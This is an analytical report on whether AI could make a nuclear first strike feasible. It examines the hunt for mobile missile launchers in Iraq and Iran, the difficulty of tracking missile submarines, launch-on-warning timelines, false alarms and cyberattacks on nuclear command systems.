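During the 1991 Gulf War, Iraq fired Scud missiles from mobile launchers, and the American-led coalition flew roughly 1,500 air strikes in 43 days to stop the attacks. Aircrews reported destroying about 80 launchers, and special forces claimed around 20 more. After the war, the US Air Force's official survey could not confirm that aircraft had destroyed any. According to the survey, as quoted by Loss, most of the objects the crews hit were probably decoys, tanker trucks and other vehicles that looked like launchers on infrared and radar. Iraqi crews also fired and drove away quickly, so aircraft often found little at the launch site.

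According to LB.ua's *How to hunt missiles and the crews who launch them* (2026), Iraq ended the war with dozens of missiles ready to fire and at least ten launchers. The bombing did much more damage to fixed sites and missile factories than to mobile launchers.

The United States prepared far more thoroughly for its 2003 invasion of Iraq than it had for the 1991 war. Fifteen intelligence agencies and military commands worked out where Scuds might operate, which roads they could use and where they could hide. Iraq never fired one, so these preparations were never tested. Loss thinks American forces would probably have done better than in 1991, but notes that other analysts regard the earlier hunt as a poor guide to a search for long-range nuclear missiles today. Sensors have improved, but the coalition's main mistake in 1991 was counting destroyed tankers as destroyed launchers, and an attacker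 with excellent sensors could do the same if the decoys were good enough.

### The hunt for Iran's launchers

Iran is a much more recent test. Israel hunted its launchers during a twelve-day war in June 2025, and did so again with the United States in the war that began on 28 February 2026, when the two countries bombed Iran for about 40 days. FDD (2026), a Washington think tank that favours a hard line on Iran, estimated that Iran lost roughly half its launchers and between a third and a half of its ballistic missiles, and that these losses reduced its rate of fire.

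The United States and Israel disagreed about how many Iranian launchers were left. In early April, Israel Hayom (2026) reported, American assessments put the share still intact at about 50 percent, while the Israeli military thought only 20 to 25 percent still worked. Much of the gap arose because Israel, unlike the United States, counted launchers as gone if bombing had blocked the entrances to their tunnels and trapped them inside. By then both countries were bombing tunnel entrances and the bulldozers Iran could use to clear them.

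Iran used the ceasefire to dig out launchers, and American officials soon believed that it could reach 60 percent of its launchers, according to *US Estimates Iran Has 70% of Pre-War Missile Stockpile, 60% of Launchers*. By May, the American estimate for mobile launchers had risen to about 70 percent, according to The New Arab's *Despite Trump's claims, US intelligence says Iran retains 70% of missile arsenal*, while Oman Observer's *Iran retains substantial missile capabilities* cited 75 percent. The digging explains some of this increase, but some of the early counts may also have been too optimistic. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that the new intelligence suggested American leaders had overestimated the damage they could do to missile sites.

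Iran could still attack after the war. In November, Lior Ben Ari (2026) reported for the Israeli news site Ynet that Iran had struck a neighbouring country twice in 48 hours. American intelligence then estimated that Iran had 1,500 to 2,500 missiles, at least half its pre-war stock. Officials admitted that they had difficulty tracking the exact number, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Iran still has thousands of missiles despite war, US intelligence says*.

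For countries under conventional missile attack, a lower rate of fire is a real success. A disarming nuclear strike has to meet a far higher standard, and one that left half the launchers after five weeks would have failed completely. The percentages from Iran don't apply directly to a nuclear strike, because nuclear weapons would have collapsed some tunnels that ordinary bombs only blocked. A trapped launcher also can't retaliate until someone digs it out, which might give a nuclear attacker time to strike again. But American and Israeli aircraft could keep returning to Iran for weeks, and no attacker could count on doing that over Russia or China.

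### What faster targeting did and didn't improve

The American military has used AI to process surveillance since 2017, when the Pentagon set up Project Maven to relieve analysts who were manually reviewing drone video of the Islamic State group. Loss cites a former Marine artillery officer who had spent months compiling a list of the group's weapons stores in western Iraq. The foreign policy think tank FPRI (2020) described the hunt for mobile missiles as a proving ground where the United States, China and Russia were learning to combine AI with their other military systems.

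By 2026 targeting was much faster. Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (2026) reported that the Maven system, now supplied by the software company Palantir, helped American forces strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours. One strike in the war hit a school in Minab and killed about 120 children. Press reports citing American officials blamed the strike on outdated intelligence, too much reliance on AI and a failure to heed warnings. Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault.

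Whatever caused that strike, fast processing cannot correct an old record that nobody has checked. It may make such mistakes more common if people have less time to look at each target. The published figures do not show how many launchers Maven helped to find, so the share that Iran lost is weak evidence for or against AI's usefulness in finding them. The difficulty officials had counting Iran's missiles after the war is more informative, because a nuclear attacker would need a reliable count before deciding whether to strike.

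### What the hiders can do

The defender can make the search harder in many ways, most of them simple. The table lists the countermeasures that Pimpale and the 80,000 Hours interview describe, with the drawbacks of each for the defender and how an attacker might respond.

| Countermeasure | Effect | Cost or drawback | Possible response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moving only between satellite passes | Keeps launchers out of the images | Restricts when crews can drive | More satellites |
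| Driving faster | Enlarges the area to search and bombard | Needs suitable vehicles and roads | Shorter delays |
| Decoy launchers | Adds false targets | Ties up vehicles and crews | More warheads, or other sensors |
| Metal mesh over roads | Blocks radar | Blocks phone and GPS signals underneath | Cameras pointing straight down |
| Opaque fabric over the mesh | Blocks cameras too | Poor visibility for other drivers | Lasers that detect exhaust gas |
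| Radar jamming | Drowns the echo in noise | Reveals where the jammer is | Cameras |
| Attacks on satellites | Opens gaps in coverage | Highly provocative in peacetime | Replacement satellites |

None of these requires advanced AI. Jammers that create convincing false echoes would be harder to make, because the defender would need detailed knowledge of the enemy's radar. AI could help a defender design better deceptions, but a state well behind in AI could still put nets over its roads. Ukraine has already built mesh tunnels to protect roads from drones. Pimpale thinks the low-tech measures against radar would take a few months, and suggests covering a few hundred miles of remote, government-owned road so that civilians could keep using their phones elsewhere. New satellites would take at least a year or two, even if AI did much of the design work.

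That difference in timing favours the defender as long as it knows about the threat. Pimpale therefore considers secret development especially valuable to an attacker. A defender that waits for proof of the threat may start building its tunnels too late. MacDonald's simplest precautions don't require such proof, because crews can take cover from every satellite that might carry a suitable radar, however capable the software on the ground is.

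Later countermeasures cost the defender more. A laser might locate a launcher in a tunnel by detecting exhaust gas leaking through the mesh, although nobody has yet built one sensitive enough to detect a single vehicle's exhaust from orbit. The defender could respond by driving ordinary lorries through the same tunnel, using electric launchers powered by a rail, or sealing the tunnel and giving it its own ventilation. Pimpale compares the result to the vast shelter networks that the United States considered for its MX missile in the 1980s and abandoned. The launcher might still survive, but its owner would have replaced a cheap force that could go almost anywhere with an expensive one confined to a few known tunnels. An attacker with enough warheads could bombard those tunnels from end to end.

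## Finding missile submarines

An attacker with enough warheads might bombard a few known tunnels from end to end, but no arsenal is large enough to bombard a whole ocean. The attacker would therefore have to find every missile submarine at sea and still know where each one was when the strike began.

### Why submarines are hard to find

The ocean covers about two-thirds of the planet and averages about four kilometres deep, as the US Navy officer McGeehan notes in an essay on the sea-based deterrent. American missile submarines can patrol tens of millions of square kilometres of it. Seawater stops radar and scatters light, so navies search mainly by listening.

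Sound carries well in water, but a modern submarine makes very little. Its designers isolate the machinery from the hull to contain vibrations, and they shape the propeller to turn quietly. Any sound that escapes must be detected against the noise of the sea. *Undersea nuclear forces* (Stefanick, 2025) reports that this noise can change by a factor of 100 between winter and summer in the deep South China Sea. In the Barents Sea, where Russian boats patrol, it has been rising about tenfold every decade as shipping increases. Such changes can shorten a listening sensor's range more than decades of work on quieter submarines have.

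### What each sensor picks up

Passive sonar uses underwater microphones to pick up sound without emitting any. Chinese researchers cited by Stefanick estimated how far away two American systems could detect Chinese submarines around the Miyako Strait, a 250-kilometre-wide passage from the East China Sea to the Pacific.

| Listening array | Slow submarine | Fast submarine |
|---|---|---|
| Towed behind a ship | 1–6 km | 3–49 km |
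| Fixed to the seabed | 5–63 km | 50–90 km |

Missile submarines patrol slowly, so the shorter detection ranges apply. Even with a range of 60 kilometres, one array would cover only about a thousandth of a patrol area of 10 million square kilometres. A single array gives the direction of a sound but not a reliable distance.

Active sonar sends out a pulse and listens for the echo, so it can find a submarine that makes no noise. But the submarine's crew can hear the pulse from much farther away than the searcher can hear the echo, which gives them time to turn away. Navies can partly solve this by separating the transmitter from a field of silent receivers, so the crew can't tell where the receivers are. The pulses still reveal where the transmitters are, but this matters less to a navy working in its own waters.

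Magnetic detectors detect the distortion that a steel hull causes in the earth's magnetic field. Their range is about one kilometre. Some supporters of new quantum detectors claim six, but the distortion weakens with the cube of distance, so the signal at six kilometres is 216 times weaker than at one. Stefanick thinks an instrument that sensitive would be very easy to fool with decoys.

Radar can't detect a deep submarine directly, but it might detect the submarine's wake. A moving submarine leaves turbulence and underwater waves that sometimes reach the surface some distance behind it, and radar satellites can pick up the pattern under the right conditions. The pattern fades if the submarine is slow or deep, or if the wind is strong. Missile submarines normally patrol slowly and at depth, and there is no public evidence that a satellite can find them reliably without many false alarms.

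Lasers fired from aircraft or satellites can penetrate perhaps 200 metres of water. Detecting a submarine this way from orbit would be very difficult. A satellite moves at about seven kilometres a second, so hitting a ten-metre-wide hull with three pulses would require about 2,000 pulses a second and a laser of around two kilowatts. Cloud blocks the beam, and average cloud cover over the Taiwan Strait is between 50 and 80 percent. Any other object ten metres across would produce a false contact.

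A submarine's reactor gives off antineutrinos, particles that no hull can block. They pass through detectors almost as easily, so detecting enough of them takes a very large detector. *Locating nuclear-powered submarines with antineutrinos* (2026) revisits the old idea of finding submarines this way because detectors have improved greatly over the past 30 years.

Underwater drones could carry some of these sensors closer to the target, but they run out of energy. Researchers at China's Dalian Naval Academy calculated that a large drone with an improved power source could travel at 9.3 kilometres an hour for about 12 days, covering 2,780 kilometres. At twice that speed it would last about 30 hours. Missile submarines stay at sea for months, so drones would have to follow them in relays. Stefanick calculates that if a drone can call a replacement from up to 10 kilometres away, a patrol area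 of 10 million square kilometres needs about 100,000 drones, spaced 10 kilometres apart and always ready. Bigger batteries would not reduce that number, because it depends on how far the drones can signal. A signal loud enough to carry 10 kilometres would probably also alert the submarine.

### Following a whole fleet

As with launchers, a single detection is of little use unless the attacker can strike at once or keep track of the target. A boat moving at 10 kilometres an hour could be anywhere in an area of about 314 square kilometres an hour after the last contact, and about 181,000 square kilometres after a day.

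Stefanick shows how long a search can take with an example in which ten American attack submarines, built to hunt other vessels, look for five missile submarines. Each missile submarine patrols its own area of 600,000 square kilometres, and the hunters know the boundaries. The attack submarines travel at 10 kilometres an hour, detect everything within 10 kilometres, never have a false alarm and face no interference.

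If the missile boats stood still, the hunters would find all five in 63 days, the time a full sweep takes. A moving boat can slip into water that a hunter has already searched, so the chance of finding it rises towards 100 percent but never reaches it. By time t, the chance of having found any given boat is roughly 1 − e^(−t/T), where T is 63 days. The hunters would have only about a 10 percent chance of having found all five boats after 60 days, and a 77 percent chance after 180 days.

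Search rate is proportional to detection range, so a sensor that worked at 100 kilometres instead of 10 would cut the search from 180 days to 18. Finishing in one day would require a range of 1,800 kilometres. These times cover only finding the submarines, but the hunters would also have to keep tracking each one they found while they looked for the rest.

Following a submarine by sound is difficult because the sound reveals only the target's direction. The hunter has to manoeuvre to work out the distance, which generally means moving faster than the target while staying just as quiet. American submarines could do this for much of the Cold War, but Stefanick thinks they are very unlikely to regain such an advantage over Russia and China.

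Satellites and seabed sensors produce separate detections of a submarine rather than following it continuously, so software has to join the detections into a track. The software may add false alarms to the track by mistake. Above a certain density of false alarms, it loses the real submarine, however much computing power it has.

Much of this analysis assumes that the attacker must track submarines throughout a long crisis or war. An attacker planning a surprise could instead wait for a day when it knows where every submarine is. Suppose it knows the position of each of five boats half the time, independently of the others. It would know all five positions at once about 3 percent of the time, or 11 days a year. It could count the boats in port from space to check that it had not missed any at sea. All five positions would still have to be correct, and everything else in the strike would have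 to be ready on one of those days.

### What AI can add

AI helps most clearly by picking faint sounds out of noise. *Seeing Through "Transparent Oceans"* (Sanchez, 2026) examined the technologies that analysts most often expect to expose submarines, including quantum sensors, satellites and advanced acoustics. It found that only AI processing of passive sonar improved detection, and Sanchez calls the gains evolutionary rather than revolutionary.

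Missile submarines are hard to find partly because, like mobile launchers among lorries, they are so rare that even very precise software produces false alarms. Operators can reduce false alarms by making the software less sensitive, but then it misses quiet boats. Better AI makes this trade-off less severe because it can learn what a particular stretch of sea normally sounds like. But published systems still do worse as the signal gets weaker relative to background noise, and no software can recover a signal that never reached the sensor. The most successful published systems combine neural networks with conventional models of how sound moves through the ocean.

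AI could also combine weak clues from several sources to reveal a submarine that none of them would reveal alone. In the 80,000 Hours interview, Winter-Levy describes the best case for the attacker as a system that merges sonar, magnetic readings and radar images of wakes with intercepted signals and reports from spies. To get the full benefit, the system needs raw data, because sensors that report only whether they have detected a submarine discard faint evidence that might have mattered in combination. Raw data is easy to send along a cable to a nearby shore but very hard to send secretly from a drone in mid-ocean.

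The drones would need AI to avoid reefs and fishing nets, interpret the sounds they detect and coordinate with each other over long periods. If AI also cut the cost of military equipment as much as Pimpale expects, a fleet of 100,000 drones would be less implausible, but its signals would be no quieter.

### How the US Navy tracked Soviet submarines

The United States once tracked many of an enemy's missile submarines. In *Stalking the Secure Second Strike*, Long and Green (2015) use this history to argue that scholars have greatly overestimated how safe hidden weapons are.

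Geography initially helped the Americans find Soviet missile submarines. Early Soviet submarine missiles had a short range, so the boats had to enter the Atlantic through the waters between Greenland, Iceland and Britain. There the US Navy had a network of seabed microphones called SOSUS. It exploited a layer of the deep ocean where sound travels most slowly. Sound leaving this layer bends back into it, so it can travel hundreds of miles with little loss. SOSUS gave attack submarines and patrol aircraft an approximate area to search.

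In 1978, the US Navy used several sources to find and trail one Soviet missile submarine. Intelligence from Norway and American spy satellites indicated that the submarine was about to leave its base, according to the Submarine Force Museum. The SOSUS array off Norway was put on alert and detected the boat as it rounded the North Cape. The American submarine *Batfish*, towing a 1,100-foot sonar array, then intercepted it in the Norwegian Sea and began to trail it. Such trailing was common enough that American submarines collided with the boats they were following at least three times in 1970 alone. It was so secret that even top secret Navy documents did not mention it until the late 1970s, the Submarine Force Museum reports.

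From the 1970s, the Soviet Union deployed Delta-class submarines, whose missiles could reach the United States from waters close to home. There, the Deltas did not have to pass the Atlantic barrier, the Soviet navy could protect them, and the water was too shallow for SOSUS to detect them from far away. The museum adds that the Soviet navy normally kept only a small part of its submarine fleet at sea, with the rest in port and ready to leave in a crisis.

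John Walker, a US Navy warrant officer, passed secrets to the Soviet Union for nearly 18 years before his arrest. His spy ring helped to reveal how well the Americans could hear Soviet submarines with SOSUS. Before that discovery, Soviet leaders may have thought their submarines were much safer than they were.

The US Navy adapted by picking up Delta submarines as they left port, sending ships with long towed sonar arrays closer to Soviet waters, and reportedly tapping undersea communication cables in the Barents Sea and the Sea of Okhotsk. Admiral David Jeremiah, who commanded the Pacific Fleet in the mid-1980s, later recalled that "we could do a body count and know exactly where they were", whether in port or at sea.

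That testimony describes one commander's confidence in a capability that nobody ever used. It also comes from a period that Owen Cote, in *The Third Battle*, calls "acoustic parity", which followed a "happy time" for American hunters between 1960 and 1980. The older Deltas were still fairly loud, which may explain some of the difference between the two accounts. Ross (2015), in *Article Review 41*, praises Long and Green's research but expects critics to object to their frequent use of words such as "likely" and "could have". Much of the evidence remains classified. Long and Green take no position on whether an American first strike would have worked.

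The Cold War showed that a submarine fleet can be exposed for years without its owner realising. But the American advantage depended on noisy Soviet submarines, their narrow exit to the open ocean and decades of investment. By the late 1980s the listening network employed about 4,000 people. A lead in AI might let a state replace some of the analysts, but it would not make Russian or Chinese submarines noisier.

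### Home waters and decoys

Russia and China still keep their missile submarines fairly close to home, in protected areas called bastions. Russia uses the Barents and Kara Seas and the Sea of Okhotsk. China probably uses the South China Sea, the Yellow Sea and nearby waters. Each country's bastions cover roughly three million square kilometres. This is much less than the area available to American submarines, but an intruder there faces aircraft, ships, mines and seabed sensors.

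While an American submarine searches a bastion for a missile boat, Chinese or Russian sensors are searching for the American submarine. If they would detect it at three times the rate at which it would find its target, there is a 75 percent chance that they detect it first. Adding sensors raises that chance. Even if the American submarine starts trailing a missile boat, the boat can lead it past a line of sensors, a tactic that Cold War analysts called "delousing".

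Decoys lengthen the search, which gives the defenders more time. The simplest is an underwater loudspeaker that plays a recording of a submarine. Shallow water makes the deception easier by removing the high frequencies that might distinguish the recording from a real boat. Russia's Rubin design bureau has advertised a more elaborate decoy, a large drone called Surrogat that can imitate a submarine and has a range of about 1,400 kilometres. It is unclear whether Surrogat is in service.

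In bastions, AI probably helps the defender more than the attacker. The defender can record the same waters for years to train its software, connect its sensors to shore by cable, recharge its drones nearby and use loud active sonar freely. The attacker has to work quietly and far from home. However, the ships and aircraft guarding a bastion can't fight elsewhere.

### Will the oceans become transparent?

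Predictions that technology will expose submarines date back to at least 2015, when Breaking Defense's *Transparent Sea* reported on a study by Bryan Clark, a former submariner. He expected low-frequency sonar, flashing LEDs and greater computing power to make submarines much easier to detect. In 2025, an article from City St George's, a university in London, suggested that AI could go from assisting the search for submarines to directing it, and that the oceans may become transparent by the 2030s. The Center for Maritime Strategy's *Unmanned Vessels Threaten to Undermine the Sea-Based Deterrent* questions whether navies can keep assuming that missile submarines will evade the unmanned vessels hunting them.

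China is building a sensor network that resembles these predictions. Graham and Singer describe its "Transparent Ocean" strategy as five layers of sensors running from the seabed to space. In August 2025, Chinese and Russian forces practised hunting submarines together near Vladivostok and shared their tracking data in real time. Chinese state media said the aim was to leave submarines nowhere to hide. The exercise showed that the two navies could link their systems close to the Russian coast, which is much easier than following quiet American boats across the Pacific.

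So far, networks like this mainly threaten submarines that enter another country's waters. Clark and Walton warn that Chinese and Russian sensors and mines could prevent American submarines from tracking Russian missile submarines. Clark's earlier prediction may therefore be coming true in a way that makes missile submarines safer, because the submarines most exposed are those sent to hunt them.

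Stefanick concludes that missile submarines will probably remain reliable second-strike forces for the next 20 years and beyond, and calls American boats at sea "essentially invulnerable" today. An ocean-wide tracking system would need a vast number of sensors that the other side could see, jam and deceive. Sanchez also thinks a threat to missile submarines is highly unlikely in the coming decades. Their case is stronger on present evidence, at least for the open ocean. Predictions that the oceans will become transparent mostly extrapolate from what sensors might do together, whereas Stefanick works through the ranges, numbers and communications a real system would need.

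Twenty years is a long time to forecast, though. Stefanick treats AI mainly as a way to process data and steer drones, and says much less about whether AI could discover new ways of sensing. In the OpenAI paper *AI and International Security*, Pruet, Makanju and colleagues (2026) imagine AI speeding up advances in undersea sensing tenfold, which would make forecasts based on the usual pace of research unreliable.

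The argument that missile submarines are safe is also weaker for a state with only one or two at sea, as Britain often has. Still, a single boat can be hard to find in the open ocean. Stefanick's ten hunters would have about a 9 percent chance of finding one submarine in 30 million square kilometres within 60 days, almost the same as their chance of finding all five boats in the smaller areas. They also might not hear one of the quietest boats from 10 kilometres away.

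Trailing is a greater danger to a small fleet. An attacker that knew each boat's position half the time would know where all five of a larger fleet's boats were on 11 days a year, but it would know where a lone boat was on about 180. It could also concentrate its sensors and submarines outside the small fleet's one or two bases. The defending navy can search the same waters for submarines waiting there, but a single failure to notice a trailing submarine could expose every weapon it has at sea.

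## Beating the warning and command systems

To catch silo missiles on the ground, an attacker has to move faster than the victim's warning and command systems, or slow those systems down. The victim has to launch these missiles before accurate warheads arrive or risk losing them, while a submarine captain who loses contact with home can wait hours or days before retaliating.

### Thirty minutes, step by step

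To launch on warning, a state must detect the attack, confirm that it is real, inform its leaders, get a decision, send the order and fire. *The U.S. Nuclear Launch Decision Process* (Blair, 2019) estimates how long each step would take the United States after a Russian missile launch.

| Minutes after Russian launch | What happens |
|---|---|
| 1 | Satellites detect the heat of the missile engines |
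| 4 | Warning crews report how confident they are that the threat is real |
| 4–9 | Officials notify the president and call advisers into a conference |
| 9–10 | The head of Strategic Command briefs the president on the threat and the options |
| 10–15 | Ground radars pick up the missiles in mid-flight |
| 10–17 | The president hears updates and deliberates |
| 17–20 | The president chooses an option and proves their identity with a code, and the Pentagon sends the order |
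| 20–22 | Launch crews check the order and prepare the missiles |
| 22–27 | Silo missiles launch |
| 27–30 | The first Russian warheads explode |

The president has up to seven minutes in this timetable, but uses some of that time listening to updates. Lewis estimates in *Is Launch Under Attack Feasible?* that this leaves two or three minutes at best to weigh options. The president alone has the authority to order a launch (Congressional Research Service, 2024), but officials still have to reach the president, and Blair notes that senior advisers sometimes fail to join the call in time, both in exercises and in real alerts.

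The timetable is so tight that a short delay at any step could matter, even if the attacker has destroyed nothing. Suppose 400 silo missiles launch at an even rate between minutes 22 and 27, and the attacker's warheads hit every silo at minute 30. All 400 missiles escape, the last of them three minutes before the warheads land. If a doubtful sensor reading or a dropped call delays the launches by five minutes, 160 missiles are still in their silos at minute 30, and if the delay is eight minutes, all 400 are.

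In a real attack, warheads would arrive over several minutes, and a president who feared running out of time could cut the discussion short. Estimates of American launch speed also differ. In a declassified 1975 report (National Security Archive, 2019), RAND estimated that missiles would reach high altitude about seven minutes after the president's decision. Blair's timetable allows five to ten minutes just for them to leave their silos.

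Missiles launched from submarines near the coast could arrive in about 10 minutes, or less than five for coastal targets by Pimpale's estimate. In Blair's timetable, the president has only just heard the first briefing at minute 10. Lieber and Press expected Russian leaders to need at least 15 minutes to absorb a warning and respond, which is partly why Russia fails to fire in time in their 2006 scenario.

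Beating the warning and command systems needs AI less than any other part of a first strike. Pimpale calls it the most mature of the capabilities an attacker would need, because the submarines and missiles already exist. But the attacker would have to bring many submarines close to the enemy's coast at once, and each additional submarine makes it more likely that the enemy detects one and goes on alert.

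Even if an attack arrived before the victim could respond, it would destroy only some of the victim's weapons. Silo missiles carry less than a quarter of America's deployed warheads. American submarines would not begin firing until minutes 35 to 40 in Blair's timetable, after the first Russian warheads had landed, and bombers based in the United States would take 8 to 12 hours to attack.

### Warning systems and launch policies

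The United States has the most thorough warning system. According to the National Security Archive, its first warning radars gave about 15 minutes' notice because they could not detect a missile until it rose above the horizon. Satellites that detect the heat of a launch roughly doubled the warning time. The current network has six main satellites in high orbits that keep pace with the earth's rotation, plus sensors on other satellites, according to Sodders's *Space System Command Celebrates Five Year Anniversary*. The first of a new generation of satellites, designed to detect faster and dimmer missiles, has been ready for launch since January 2026. Radars in places such as Alaska, Greenland and Britain provide a second source of information.

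American governments have kept the option to launch on warning but have tried not to depend on it. A critique from Carter's presidency said that a president could decide to retaliate within minutes but should not have to. Chambers, Warden and colleagues (2019), in *Presidential Decision Time Regarding Nuclear Weapons Employment*, a study requested by Congress, found the same policy across several administrations. They argue that the pressure to launch quickly would be high only in a massive attack that looked likely to succeed. If an enemy aimed at a few silos, hundreds of other missiles and the submarines would remain.

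The option still helps to deter an attack, because an attacker can't be sure the president won't use it. Pimpale quotes a 1981 directive that Soviet planners should be left with "strong uncertainty" about how the United States would respond. This policy is under review again. In March 2026 the Pentagon's policy chief, Elbridge Colby, told senators that there would be no formal Nuclear Posture Review, the document in which an administration usually sets out its nuclear policy. He called the declared policy of the 2018 review "very good", according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *US Won't Update Nuclear Posture Review*. By August the Pentagon was instead working on a less formal "nuclear strategy review", according to the Arms Control Association's *Anticipating the Good, the Bad, and the Ugly* (2026).

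Russia has had a harder time getting early warning, partly because the Soviet Union had no territory as close to the American missile fields as the sites in Canada, Greenland and Britain where the United States could put its radars. Soviet radars would therefore have confirmed an attack too late for leaders to respond before impact. Soviet planners generally preferred to absorb the attack and then retaliate, trusting their silos and mobile launchers. According to Pimpale, Russia now has complete radar coverage around its borders and six of a planned ten warning satellites. A policy announced in 2024 allows Russia to consider using nuclear weapons once it has reliable information that a massive air and missile attack has been launched and is crossing its border. Pimpale reads this as an official policy of launching on warning, but doubts that outsiders can know what Russia would do in practice.

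China is changing fastest. Its warning satellites can reportedly detect a missile within about 90 seconds of launch and alert a command centre within three or four minutes, according to Erickson's (2025) summary of the Pentagon's latest report on the Chinese military. That is about as fast as the first steps in Blair's American timetable. Breaking Defense's *China military buildup leaves US increasingly vulnerable* (2025) reports that the Pentagon also thinks China has probably loaded more than 100 of its new silos with missiles intended for an "early warning counterstrike". The Heritage Foundation notes that Chinese forces practised firing several long-range missiles in quick succession in December 2024.

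China's government says its nuclear policy has not changed, and a white paper of November 2025 repeated its promise never to use nuclear weapons first, according to Liang (2026), in *Beijing Fills Missile Silos, Claims Continuity*. Some American officials have concluded that China has given up this promise. The Center for Global Security Research's *Continuity and Change in China's Nuclear Posture* (2026) describes this as a possible explanation for the buildup, but not necessarily the most likely one. Launching on warning would be consistent with the promise if the warning was correct, but if it was false, China would have started a nuclear war.

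### False alarms

Warning systems have produced several serious false alarms:

- in 1967 a solar flare disrupted American warning radars, and for a time officials suspected Soviet jamming;
- in 1979 someone loaded a test scenario of a Soviet attack into the American warning system;
- in 1980 a faulty computer chip made the American system display an attack that wasn't happening;
- in 1983 a Soviet satellite mistook sunlight reflected from clouds for American missiles, which was the alarm that Petrov judged to be false.

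In one of the American incidents, an official woke the national security adviser, Zbigniew Brzezinski, to tell him that hundreds of missiles were coming. Pimpale reports that Brzezinski was a minute away from calling President Carter when he learned in a second call that it was a false alarm.

Chambers and colleagues point out that staff recognised every past false warning as false before a president had to decide whether to launch. They think the United States is extremely unlikely to launch in response to a nonexistent attack, and worry more about a president misjudging a real but confusing conflict. One safeguard they describe is that officers consider the international situation when they assess an alarm. That helps in quiet times, when an attack from nowhere seems implausible, but in a crisis it could make a false alarm more convincing.

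Errors can occur in launch orders as well as in warnings. Blair knew of an exercise in which Strategic Command mistakenly passed on a practice launch order as a real one.

Requiring two different kinds of sensor to agree is a stronger safeguard. Suppose satellites and radars each produce a serious false alarm on one day in a thousand. If the causes are unrelated, both will do so on the same day only about once in 2,700 years. A state that acted on either one alone would face a false alarm about once every 500 days.

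China may not have this safeguard, even though it has both kinds of sensor. In *Experts Indicate Evolving Safeguards for Early Warning Counterstrike Posture* (Jamestown Foundation, 2026), Richter and Tom think China probably prefers technical solutions to rules that might slow its response. Chinese experts are optimistic that AI can merge data from different sensors and tell real alarms from false ones. AI may well reduce ordinary errors. But if one program combines data from both kinds of sensor into a single assessment, a flaw in that program could cancel the benefit of having two. Richter and Tom do not expect China to automate the decision to retaliate.

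The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *AI Is Moving Into Nuclear Weapons Systems. Fail-Safe Reviews Are Critical* argues that keeping a human in charge is only a partial answer, because a leader with a few minutes to decide may have little choice but to accept an AI's assessment. The organisation wants every nuclear state to carry out regular independent reviews of its systems, including any AI in them.

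### What AI could add to a cyberattack

An attacker can gain from a cyberattack without taking control of an enemy's missiles. In the example of the 400 silo missiles, eight minutes of doubt or confusion would be enough. That makes the command system a tempting target. In *Nuclear Command and Control and Strategic Stability*, Arceneaux (2023) argues that such weaknesses in command systems undermine the common view that a second-strike capability is easy to obtain.

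Winter-Levy considers cyber operations the most plausible way AI could affect nuclear command, and the hardest to assess. Pimpale expects nuclear command systems, many of which run on old software, almost certainly contain flaws that an enemy could exploit.

Evidence from 2026 shows that AI is good at finding software flaws, with Anthropic's model Mythos as the leading example. It also shows that governments want to use AI for hacking. The Nuclear Threat Initiative cites a September 2026 Anthropic report that described attempts by states and other groups to use advanced AI for cyber and military purposes. This evidence does not show that AI can break into a nuclear command system. AI finds flaws most easily in software that it can inspect and run repeatedly, but an attacker would have little information about a secret military network and could not practice on it.

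### Why a cyberattack might not be enough

Many command systems have no connection to the internet, which makes an intrusion much harder but not impossible. Pimpale gives the example of Stuxnet, a computer worm that reached isolated machines in Iran's nuclear programme.

Nuclear states also have several ways to detect an attack and send orders. The American command system consists of more than 150 separate systems, including satellites, radars, aircraft and bunkers, according to the 80,000 Hours interview. Some nuclear command bunkers lie about 700 metres underground. If an order can travel by five independent routes, an attacker with a 90 percent chance of blocking each has only a 59 percent chance of blocking all five. A flaw shared by all the routes would greatly improve the attacker's odds, so states use different software and radio frequencies.

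The nuclear forces that are easiest to cut off from their orders also tend to be the ones that can wait longest for them. Pimpale thinks an attacker could probably delay orders to submarines, since few kinds of signal reach them underwater. Silo missiles need their orders within minutes, but interrupting those orders would be much harder if the defender had laid plenty of buried cables.

Defenders can use AI too. In *Nuclear Stability in the Age of AI*, Scharre and Depp (2026) report that the Pentagon has been adding AI to the cyber defenses of its nuclear command system, though other uses of AI have taken priority. The owner of a system can examine all of its code openly, fix what it finds and disconnect anything it doesn't trust. A state with weaker AI keeps these advantages, but they may not be enough if its rival's AI finds flaws that its own AI misses.

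An attacker would also have to keep its access until the day of the strike. Any software update or routine inspection could remove it. Even a successful attack might disrupt communications for only minutes or hours.

The greatest danger for the attacker is that the victim discovers the intrusion. A government that finds a rival inside its warning system may not be able to tell whether the rival was spying or preparing a first strike. In its 2018 Nuclear Posture Review, the United States threatened to consider using nuclear weapons if an adversary attacked its command systems (Acton 2018, *Command and Control in the Nuclear Posture Review*). Even if the victim did not respond with nuclear weapons, it could put its forces on higher alert.

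Disabling a warning system can itself alert the victim. In 1967, when solar activity disrupted radars, officials first suspected the Soviet Union. The victim might also blame the wrong country. The Institute for Defense Analyses, a research centre that advises the Pentagon, recommends planning on the assumption that nobody can immediately identify the source of such an attack. Chambers and colleagues add that a third party might hack a warning system to create a false alarm.

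### Retaliation after the leaders are gone

An attacker could also try to slow the response by killing the leaders who would order it. This would probably not prevent retaliation, because nuclear states prepare for the loss of their leaders. In the United States, if the Pentagon's command post were destroyed, several others, including one aboard an aircraft, could send out a launch order. Past presidents have also given some military commanders advance authority to use nuclear weapons in certain circumstances, although the details remain secret.

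Pimpale guesses that passing authority to someone else would delay a response by about 10 minutes. That could be long enough to prevent a launch on warning, but a nuclear explosion in a capital city would kill far more people than a strike limited to remote silos. It could also kill the only people able to surrender or agree to a ceasefire, leaving the surviving commanders with orders to retaliate and nobody able to cancel them.

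Accounts of Russia's Perimeter system, also known as Dead Hand, differ on how automated it is. Winter-Levy describes it as automatic, whereas Pimpale agrees with most accounts that people, in this case a crew in a bunker, make the final decision to launch. Pimpale cites an interview with a retired Soviet general, Danilevich, who said that planners briefly considered full automation but thought the risk of accidental war was too great. Pimpale's account is probably more accurate because it is more detailed and relies on testimony from someone involved in Soviet planning.

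Perimeter is reportedly still in use. It can make a hasty launch less likely, because leaders who expect retaliation to happen without them have less reason to act on an uncertain warning. The system fits the older Soviet preference for absorbing an attack before responding.

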